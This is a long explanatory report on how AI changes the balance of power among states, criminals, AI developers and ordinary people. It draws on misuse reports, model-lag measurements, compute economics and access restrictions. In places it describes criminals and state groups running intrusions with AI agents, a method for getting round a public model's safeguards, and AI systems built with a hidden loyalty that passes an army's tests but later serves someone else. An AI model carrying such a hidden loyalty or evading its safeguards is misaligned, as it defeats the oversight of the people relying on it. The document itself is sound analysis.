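The attackers also used different tools. Four in five of the banned accounts used Claude Code, which can run programs and act on the results. Forum members mostly discussed chatbots and coding assistants, and before 2026 they said almost nothing about using agents for the routine work of a criminal business. RAND saw novices fail at challenges that an agent later solved within an hour, which suggests that this difference could matter a lot.

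Finally, the two teams measured different things. Guru and colleagues rated how worrying a person's use of AI was, while Hughes and colleagues looked for changes in how criminals work and earn money. A beginner who gets an agent to write working malware could receive a high risk score even if they then find no victims or buyers, and so nothing changes on the forums.

The two studies suggest that AI has greatly increased what a minority of less skilled attackers can do but has not yet made most forum members capable attackers. The total harm depends heavily on the size of that minority, which neither study can measure. Skilled attackers also gained in both studies. They were the main beneficiaries on the forums, and a suspected state-sponsored group had the highest score in Anthropic's data.

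### Has the gap between states and criminals closed?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes the stronger claim that AI has collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which a political hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, summed up the report as saying that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals.

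The company selected its most notable cases and says they are not typical. They are good evidence of what some attackers can now do, but not of how many can do it. All but one of the cases involved models less capable than Anthropic's best, and the exception was an attempt to copy a model.

In one case, a group that Anthropic links to Russian state espionage used AI at every stage of its work against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Much of the process ran automatically. The group stole technology from drone manufacturers and, in a separate intrusion, more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency.

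The criminal cases had at least as many victims. Anthropic suspects that several of the criminals were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another stole data from thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

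A count of victims doesn't show what attackers can do with the material they steal. A criminal can sell a drone design or demand a ransom for it. A government at war can have its engineers use the design to improve its own drones and look for ways to defeat the enemy's. The criminal and the government may now need similar amounts of labour to steal the design, but the government still gains more power from it.

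Some of the criminals in these cases were not beginners. Anthropic describes the attackers it discusses alongside ShinyHunters as advanced, and says they used AI to speed up opportunistic crime. CyberScoop mentions Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for hacking tools and may have had plenty of technical training. These cases are better evidence that small groups are catching up with states than that novices are catching up with experts.

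Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a clearer example of a novice, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This person made a product and found other criminals to buy it, which is more than most forum members managed. But this is a single case, and the buyers may have been more skilled than the seller.

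The September report also covers surveillance, conventional weapons and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions state surveillance and weapons software, and says the report includes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Writing weapons software counts as planning, in the terms used for other projects. The software helps most when the user already has weapons to run it on or a factory that can make them. Surveillance software also helps a government more, because a government has the legal authority to act on what the software finds.

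Records of weapons work are also harder to check than records of data theft, which the affected company can often confirm. Work on a weapon may have no victim for years, and a banned account shows only that someone sought help, not that the weapon exists or that AI improved it. These records are therefore better evidence of interest in using AI for weapons than of how much AI helps.

### Scoring the forecast

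With these records, we can check each task in the NCSC's grid. The scores cover attackers' use of AI up to late 2026, some months beyond the end of the agency's two-year forecast.

| Task | What the records show | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Researching a target | Agents search cheaply for weak systems, for criminals and state-linked groups alike | Right that all would use AI; no evidence that novices gained more |
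| Phishing and other deception | Common in scams and espionage, but forum members report little extra profit | Use as expected; the "significant" gain for novices is unproven |
| Making malicious software | The most common use among banned accounts; examples range from a novice seller to Russian state espionage | Plausible for novices, too low for organised criminals |
| Moving through a network | Rare among banned accounts, but present in the most serious cases | Reasonable at first, too low by 2026 |
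| Taking data out | Very large thefts by both criminals and state-linked groups | Right that all would gain; no ranking possible |

The grid was most accurate on direction and least accurate on movement through a network, where the NCSC expected little or no help for anyone. Conditions inside a victim's network change as the attacker works, so a chatbot can't do much there, but an agent can observe the changes and respond. The agency said its forecast assumed no major breakthrough in AI. Capable agents may not count as one, but they had a large effect on this task.

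The NCSC was more accurate in forecasting that states would lead than in explaining why. It expected them to benefit from private training data and their own models, but the group behind the November 2025 campaign used a commercial product. Russian hackers have adapted open-source models rather than building their own from scratch, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. The NCSC did write in 2024 that such advantages might fade as good models spread.

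States have kept other advantages, including permanent staff, protection from arrest and a use for stolen secrets. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a lecture that about 75% were believed to be linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That figure isn't limited to attacks that used AI, so it can't show whether AI widened the states' lead, but states were still linked to most of these incidents after three years of widely available chatbots.

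The agency has since forecast that hostile states will probably carry out repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure over the next two years. To score this forecast properly, investigators would need to record whether each attacker used AI, how skilled the attacker was and whether the attack succeeded. They would need totals as well as shares, because novices' share of successful attacks can rise even when more skilled attackers account for most of the increase in those attacks.

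## Find out who can get the best models, and how much they can run

Most of the attackers in these records used AI they could buy or download, and few had the best model of the day. How much actors gain from the next model will depend on how soon they can get it, if at all, and how much they can afford to run it.

### Why cheaper AI helps leaders and followers alike

Training an AI model to a given standard gets cheaper every year, which might seem to favour small developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why leaders can stay ahead anyway. They treat a model's performance as the result of two conversions:

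performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h turns dollars into computing operations, and it improves as chips provide more operations per dollar. The function f_a turns those operations into performance, such as accuracy at predicting the next word, and it improves as researchers find better training methods. Together, they show how much performance a given investment in computing buys.

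When either function improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford to train a model that reaches it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which every actor gets more performance from its existing budget. Leaders benefit from this too, so they reach each new capability first, while older capabilities spread to everyone else.

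The cost of training AI models has fallen quickly. In 2017, training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000, and by 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. In both cases, the cost fell by a factor of three to four each year.

In an invented example, a capability initially costs 1,000 units of money to train, efficiency triples every year, and three developers have fixed budgets.

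| Developer | Budget | Years until it can train the capability | What its budget buys after 4.2 years, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Mid-sized company | 100 | 2.1 | 10,000 |
| Small group | 10 | 4.2 | 1,000 |

The small group must wait about 4.2 years, which is the solution for t in 10 × 3^t = 1,000. When it catches up with the leader's old model, the leader can afford a training run worth 100 times as much as the small group's, the same advantage it had at the start. Any one capability therefore spreads fast, which matters to people who fear it, but a small company hoping to compete with the leader is no closer to catching up.

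Returns to computing usually diminish, so a hundred times as much makes a model less than a hundred times as useful. But real leaders also spend more each year. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that large developers were doubling their spending on training every two years. At that pace, the leader would be spending about 4,300 units after 4.2 years, worth about 430,000 at starting prices. Leaders have also become more secretive about their methods, so smaller developers no longer get every improvement. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design and training data in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

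### When followers catch up sooner

Followers catch up when a task has a performance ceiling, a point beyond which a better model makes no practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The leader has had almost nothing to gain since then, and everyone else has reached the same standard. Some harmful tasks, such as writing fraudulent emails, probably have low ceilings too.

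Competition can have the opposite effect, because a small lead may be enough to win. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can earn a profit, and legal disputes, where each side only has to beat the other. A leader can even keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Google, for instance, made it less convenient to switch to an equally good competitor by building its chatbot into its search engine and office software. A leader can also use early profits to reach the scale needed to make later products cheaply.

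Few people train their own model, although the example assumes that everyone has to. Most pay to use a developer's model over the internet, and the developer can watch for misuse and cut them off. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without paying for the training. The small group in the example then only has to wait until somebody publishes a good enough model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't recall the copies.

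Theft saves the thief the cost of training as well. Pilz and colleagues expect attempts by competitors, states and major terrorist groups. These are all fairly strong actors, so theft would help weak ones mainly if the thief published the model. A subtler method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that the Chinese developer Z.ai had made GLM-5.2 by distilling two American models. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the researchers are right, anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 benefits from money that American companies spent on training.

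### How far behind are the free models?

An open-weight model's lag is the time since a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, first performed as well. The best open-weight models of early 2026 lagged by four months on average on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and in October the best one was six to seven months behind at computer security.

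Governments also measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields, including mathematics and software engineering.

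Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included private ones that outsiders can't study. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

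Measuring the lag in months also doesn't show how much ability changed in that time. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability in two closed models, and it warned that its figures can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, performed significantly below the most recent leading models. People who need only last year's hacking ability can already download a model that has it, but those who need the ability of the April models may have to wait longer than the average lag suggests.

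### What the same performance costs

The price of getting the same work done has dropped within months. AISI compared pairs of models on security tasks that both models always solved. Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28, about one forty-fifth as much. The drop was much smaller between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, released four months apart, from $15.17 to $6.12.

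These comparisons are between cheap open models and expensive closed ones. CAISI also compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a low-priced American model of similar ability, and found that DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. The largest savings therefore go to buyers who were paying for a flagship model and can accept one that is a few months behind. Buyers who already chose their models by price gain less.

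The newest models have become cheaper as well, though they still cost more than older ones. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's strongest model in April cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, according to its *Project Glasswing* announcement. Fortune (2026) reports that its two successors, released in June, cost $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written.

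People who run models on a home computer face a stricter limit. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance from a year or less earlier. The programmer Simon Willison was running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop in November 2026, according to the list of recent articles on his blog (2026). That model has 27 billion parameters, or weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). If software compresses each parameter to half a byte, the smaller model needs about 14 gigabytes of memory and the larger one needs about 1,400, more than any ordinary laptop has.

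The "freely available" models a person can use therefore depend on where they run them. A person who rents a powerful server can use an open-weight model perhaps four to eight months behind the best, but has to pay a company that may keep records. For complete privacy at home, they may have to accept a model about a year behind that runs slowly and handles one job at a time.

### Quality and quantity

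Two actors with the same model can still have very unequal power, because one can run far more of it. At equal prices, an organisation that spends $2 million a month gets 10,000 times as much agent work as a person who spends $200. AISI tested agents on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. Each run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, though not every run completed the attack. At that price, $200 pays for two runs and $2 million pays for about 23,500.

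Whether 10,000 times the work gives a useful advantage depends on the job. Suppose an actor has one goal, can tell when an attempt has worked, and makes attempts that succeed or fail independently:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

| Chance per attempt | With 1 attempt | With 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | Almost 100% |
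| 0.01% | 0.01% | 63% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1% |

On the easiest job, the small spender needs only a few more tries to come close to the large spender's chance of success. The large budget matters most in the middle rows, where a person with one attempt will almost certainly fail and an organisation with thousands will probably succeed. In the last row, neither is likely to succeed, and a better model would help more than a larger budget. The calculation overstates the large spender's chances because it treats attempts as independent, whereas copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

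When an actor has many goals, its gains rise more evenly with spending, because each extra payment buys another result. Epoch AI's page on open-weight models describes an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases. The model worked from security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. An individual could save up for one, while a criminal company could pay for one every time a new version came out.

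#### A search by 950 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, which biologists use to edit genes. That is about 20,000 hours of work, which would have taken a single agent running day and night more than two years. Searching a database suits this approach because each agent can search a different part without waiting for the others.

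How much the agents added is in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen team's unpublished work. The team had shared that work with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If the two findings are the same, a university group made the discovery without 950 agents, and the agents' main advantage was speed. As of early October, nobody knew what the CRISPR-like system does.

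#### Two factoring records

Factoring records from the same month show more clearly what a large computer adds. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. Researchers compete to factor published challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026), Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Cognition's agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

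The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors, which is work for a skilled programmer. A person at home could ask an agent for much the same program, but would have had to rent the machines to run it, while Lu and Weis could use their employers' idle ones. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of such processors. Once AI had made the programming easy, the main limit was computing power, which most individuals don't have on the scale that large companies and states do.

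AI developers have the greatest advantage in how much AI they can run. They pay what a token costs to produce, while everyone else pays the listed price. Pilz and colleagues add that some developers design their own chips, which their staff probably get earlier and more cheaply than customers do. Even if performance reaches a ceiling and every actor's model is equally good, a developer can run more copies and run them faster.

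#### Large employers and poor countries

Ordinary companies can also buy in bulk. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian technology company, will give Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. At the individual price of $20 a month, this would cost $1 million a month. Each employee might get no more from Claude than a freelancer does, but the company can direct all 50,000 towards its own projects. A three-person firm that adopts AI just as fully has only three people using it.

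Differences in income and internet access between countries affect who can use AI models at all. A subscription that costs an American an hour's wages may cost someone in a poorer country several days' pay, and most people in Chad still lack the internet connection needed to use it. As rich countries move from chatbots to large numbers of agents, the gap between countries in how much work agents do could grow even while more Chadians get online.

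### Who got the strongest models in 2026

Until April 2026, anyone with enough money could usually get the best model on the market. Anthropic then decided not to sell its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through the project, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before others had similar models.

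| Date | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview goes to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5; a small number of Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models from all customers after a US government order |
| 26 June | The government clears Mythos 5 for selected US organisations |
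| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a pause in the general release of new frontier models |

#### Who was admitted

The 11 partners named in April included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorganChase, as well as the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. The first companies admitted were therefore among those best able to pay, though Anthropic also promised participants up to $100 million in free use.

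These companies were chosen because billions of people rely on their software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the 150 partners added later had to meet security requirements, are based in more than 15 countries, and include suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company that built a village clinic's booking site would not qualify by that standard, but it would benefit from repairs to the software its site depends on.

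Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. About 200 organisations had been admitted, so at most one in 500 had them, and the restriction excluded small defenders as well as attackers.

#### What the public version lacks

The June release gave the public most of the same ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 does not answer requests about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, and gives worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic passes blocked requests to an older model. Fortune reports Anthropic's early figure that at least 95% of sessions used only Fable's own answers, so an architect or an accountant would rarely have noticed the difference.

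Unlike the other restrictions, the one on building AI also covers customers who might become Anthropic's competitors. The company's own researchers use its models to develop the next ones, but a customer who pays the full price can't get that help, which is the most useful kind for catching up with the leader.

Price also limited how much people could use the best public model. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it for the first week, and then had to buy credits. A $20 subscription therefore did not guarantee unlimited use.

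#### What a government could take away

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no quick way to check nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The government acted because of a method for getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could do everything the method revealed.

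US organisations regained access first. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reports that the government cleared about 100 of them to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fortune (2026) quotes the Commerce Secretary referring to "certain trusted partners". When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. A guide on a personal website, mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* (2026), describes the successor to Mythos 5 as limited to US organisations in September.

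Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The state where a developer is based can decide who uses its model, even though the developer owns it. A ministry or hospital in another country that depends on such a model could lose access within hours. This makes an open-weight model more attractive to governments outside the United States, even if the model is eight months behind, because nobody else can switch off a copy running on their own machines.

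#### What developers keep for themselves

Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones count from the closed model's release, but its developer may have used it long before then. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the Anthropic-critical blog Tech Trenches, cites a post in which Amodei wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June. An open-weight model that matched Mythos four to seven months after the June release would therefore come eight to eleven months after Anthropic's own staff had it. Google DeepMind also had at least one unreleased system in May 2026, a mathematics assistant that Epoch AI includes in its list of models.

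Developers slowed the training and release of new models further in the autumn. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks and at first released it only to a limited group of users, while its largest planned training run was reportedly on hold. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time partly to set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft.

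Delaying the training of new models gives competitors time to catch up with the leader, but delaying a model's release leaves the developer and its approved customers with a model that nobody else can use. The gap between them and the public then grows for as long as the delay lasts. Better security makes it harder for anyone, even a state, to close that gap by stealing the model.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can check when training begins. Outsiders can't check the models a company uses internally either. They can measure how far a free model is behind the best one on sale, but they mostly have to rely on what developers choose to disclose to know how far ahead developers are of their own customers.

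## Ask how many people a plan still needs

An employer who replaces staff with AI agents no longer has to persuade people to do the work. Rulers, generals and executives have always depended on large numbers of people, any of whom could refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go on strike. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Surveillance has needed people too. Etzioni's essay in GeekWire summarises the historian Yuval Noah Harari's point that a state once needed large numbers of informants to watch everyone, which was expensive, whereas AI can do it for pennies.

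If AI agents took over most of this work, leaders would need far fewer people to go along with them. This is the main argument for expecting AI to cause power concentration, in which a few people hold a growing share of economic, military or political power.

### Fewer helpers, fewer refusals

In an invented example, a leader has an illegal plan that fails if even one helper refuses to take part. Each helper independently has a 5% chance of refusing.

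chance that nobody refuses = 0.95^(number of helpers)

| Helpers needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 1 | 95% |

If AI did the work of 90 of the 100 helpers, the plan would be about 100 times as likely to go ahead without anyone refusing. Replacing only 50 would still leave it with a 92% chance of failure, so helpers could still stop most such plans after half the work was automated.

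The assumption that helpers decide independently is doubtful, because people in one organisation hear the same orders and the same excuses. Suppose instead that half of all such plans come with a cover story so good that nobody refuses, and that in the other half each helper has a 10% chance of refusing. The average chance that a helper refuses is still 5%, but nobody refuses in 50% of plans with 100 helpers and 67% of plans with ten. The 100 helpers here are a weak check on the leader, so replacing them with AI adds little to the leader's power.

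The formula also assumes that one refusal stops the plan. If the leader needed only 90 of the 100 helpers, at least that many would stay 99% of the time. A general can replace a few officers who won't obey, but can't take back a secret that one of them has told a newspaper. The calculation therefore fits plans that depend on secrecy better than plans that depend on having many people, unless the first few refusals encourage others to refuse.

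AI models can refuse too. Suppose that copies of one model replace the 90 helpers, and that the model also has a 5% chance of refusing. If all the copies make the same decision, they add only as much risk as one extra person, and the plan has a 57% chance of going ahead without a refusal. If the developer had trained the model to refuse such plans 90% of the time, that chance would be 6%. For a leader who could retrain the model never to refuse, or who already had such a model, it would again be 60%.

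It also matters which people are left. The remaining ten might include the only engineers who can keep the AI running, or the only workers who can deliver fuel. People who do a tenth of the work can stop all of it by going on strike if nobody else can do their step.

### Small groups depend on people as well

Violent groups have the same problem on a smaller scale, since any recruit may be an informer. Suppose each member has a 20% chance of giving the plan away. A plan that needs ten members then has an 11% chance of staying secret, and one that needs two has a 64% chance. AI that did the other eight members' work would therefore make the plan about six times as likely to stay secret. This gain is smaller than the leader's hundredfold gain as a ratio, but almost as large in percentage points (53 compared with 59).

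A person who already works alone has no helpers to replace, but gains by being able to try something that used to take a team. These actors still differ greatly in what they can do once nobody is stopping them, because the general has an army and the two conspirators may have only a laptop.

### Coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied the argument to seizures of government in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They think advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that they would pass the army's tests but later act for someone other than the army. Or a few insiders could reserve for themselves an AI far better than anyone else's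 at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

The first route favours people who already run a state, and the second favours AI developers. 80,000 Hours describes another route, in which a company or country with a large lead in hacking takes over or disables many military AI systems at once. A small group could try this too, but its hacking would need to be well ahead of the army's defences.

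Coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power, because the plotters persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. An automated army would have far fewer people to persuade and far fewer who might step in to stop the coup.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are less sure that coups would become easier. They agree that control of an automated army would be more centralised, since orders would no longer need the cooperation of many people. But software can enforce limits more strictly than social norms do. An army could, for instance, build its systems to reject any order to act inside the country without a court's approval. Whether that protects anyone depends on who can change the software, and a leader who could change it alone would face less resistance than one who commands soldiers.

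These scenarios concern armies that don't exist yet. The US military's Maven system helps to find thousands of targets a day, but a coup also requires occupying buildings and arresting people, and soldiers still do most of that work. A successful coup would also give the plotters control of only one government.

### When a state no longer needs its taxpayers

Drago and Laine think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can vote or rebel. A state that taxes workers earns more when those workers are educated, so it has a financial reason to build schools. If AI did nearly all the work, the state would collect its revenue from AI companies and the firms that use their products, and schools would cost it money without increasing that revenue. This is Drago and Laine's main argument, and it doesn't require a coup or even a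 conspiracy.

They expect the change to begin in offices. Companies would first hire fewer juniors, then stop hiring them, then lay people off one level at a time until a few executives directed many AI agents. Law, unions and cautious managers could slow this down, and some jobs would go much sooner than others.

Investors would also find it easier to turn money into results. At present, an investor with a billion dollars has to find talented people, work out whether they are as good as they seem and persuade them to take the money. Software that matched a gifted AI researcher could be copied for anyone able to pay for the computing. Talented people who start with nothing would then lose their main advantage over rich people who have no talent. Drago and Laine accept that, for now, AI has made it easier to start a company, because a small team can do more without hiring.

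They named the intelligence curse after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer populations than countries with more varied economies. Their examples of Oman and Equatorial Guinea show how much the outcome can vary. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think rulers spend on their people when they believe they must to stay in power.

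Norway did better still, but it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine cite a study in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This suggests that existing democracies have less to fear from the intelligence curse than dictatorships do. Drago and Laine reply that AI would be worse than oil, because oil never replaced the soldiers and civil servants a government depends on.

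People can check this prediction. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If AI companies and their customers provided shares like these, governments would have much less financial reason to care about everyone else.

### Losing influence that nobody else gains

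In both of these arguments, some group of people ends up with the power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that no human does. It starts from the observation that people steer economies and governments explicitly, through votes, boycotts and strikes, and implicitly, because the economy runs on their work and spending. The implicit influence is easy to miss because it has never been absent. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour.

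Competition could undo this arrangement without anyone intending it. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses customers to a faster one that lets AI decide. As AI takes over more of the work, wages fall as a share of income, and firms focus less on what ordinary consumers want. The firms that gain from this can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for governments to protect jobs. Each step strengthens the others, even if AI improves slowly and no AI system tries to seize power.

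Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative and an absolute version of this outcome. In the relative version, people could be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what happens. In the absolute version, they could no longer afford necessities such as land and energy, because AI-run businesses would outbid them. Executives and officials might keep their titles but no longer understand the decisions made in their name. A ranking of individuals, companies and states would then leave out the AI systems that held most of the power.

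*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios like those in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) assume technology will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. That is a large assumption, because if millions of people lost their incomes, they would buy less from the companies that pay for AI, and while they could still vote, they might elect a government that restricted it. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that rich companies would lobby against such restrictions, and suggests that AI could make it harder for people to organise. The outcome probably depends on how quickly jobs disappear, since voters can respond more easily to losses spread over a decade than to losses within a year.

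### Decisions can move to headquarters

Power can also move upwards inside a company that keeps all its staff. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot. A café manager, for example, knows what the neighbours like to eat, but the chain's head office doesn't. Even if every manager sent in a full report, nobody at head office could think about all the reports at once.

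AI weakens both obstacles. It can turn what the manager knows into data that head office can use, and it can process the data from every café together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig build a model in which N managers each run one branch. When their knowledge can't be transferred, more value is created by letting the managers own the branches, because they then have more reason to invest effort in them. Once it can be transferred, central ownership is sure to create more value if:

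λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

Here λ is how many times more productive an extra bit of effort becomes when head office coordinates the branches. K is the number of branches head office can keep track of, and α measures how much of that effort's benefit a manager could get without head office.

In an invented chain of 100 cafés, α is 0.2. If head office can track only ten cafés, coordination has to make effort about 12 times as productive before the formula guarantees that central ownership is better. If AI lets head office track all 100, that threshold falls to about 1.2 times. Central ownership can also be better below these thresholds, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

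This suggests another way to read the study of customer-support staff, which Brynjolfsson also worked on. By passing good habits on to beginners, the assistant also gave the company a copy of know-how that only its best workers used to have. This made employees more equal and probably made the best of them easier to replace.

Retailers centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research in which firms that invested heavily in computing grew mainly in sales, not staff. These trends fit their model, though cheap imports and out-of-town shopping could also have caused some of them.

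The same model can also give the opposite result if head office's knowledge becomes as easy to copy as the managers', because an independent café can then use it too. People on the spot also keep an advantage in rare situations that the data doesn't cover, and in periods of upheaval, when a quick local response is worth more than coordination. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but not at a steady pace.

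### Could AI weaken states instead?

Samuel Hammond expects many governments to lose power. His essay series on AI and the state, *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), opens by imagining that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. You might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid in time to save them, but nobody would have any privacy or security. AI could likewise give millions of people an ability that only a few intelligence agencies have had, and no government could easily take it back.

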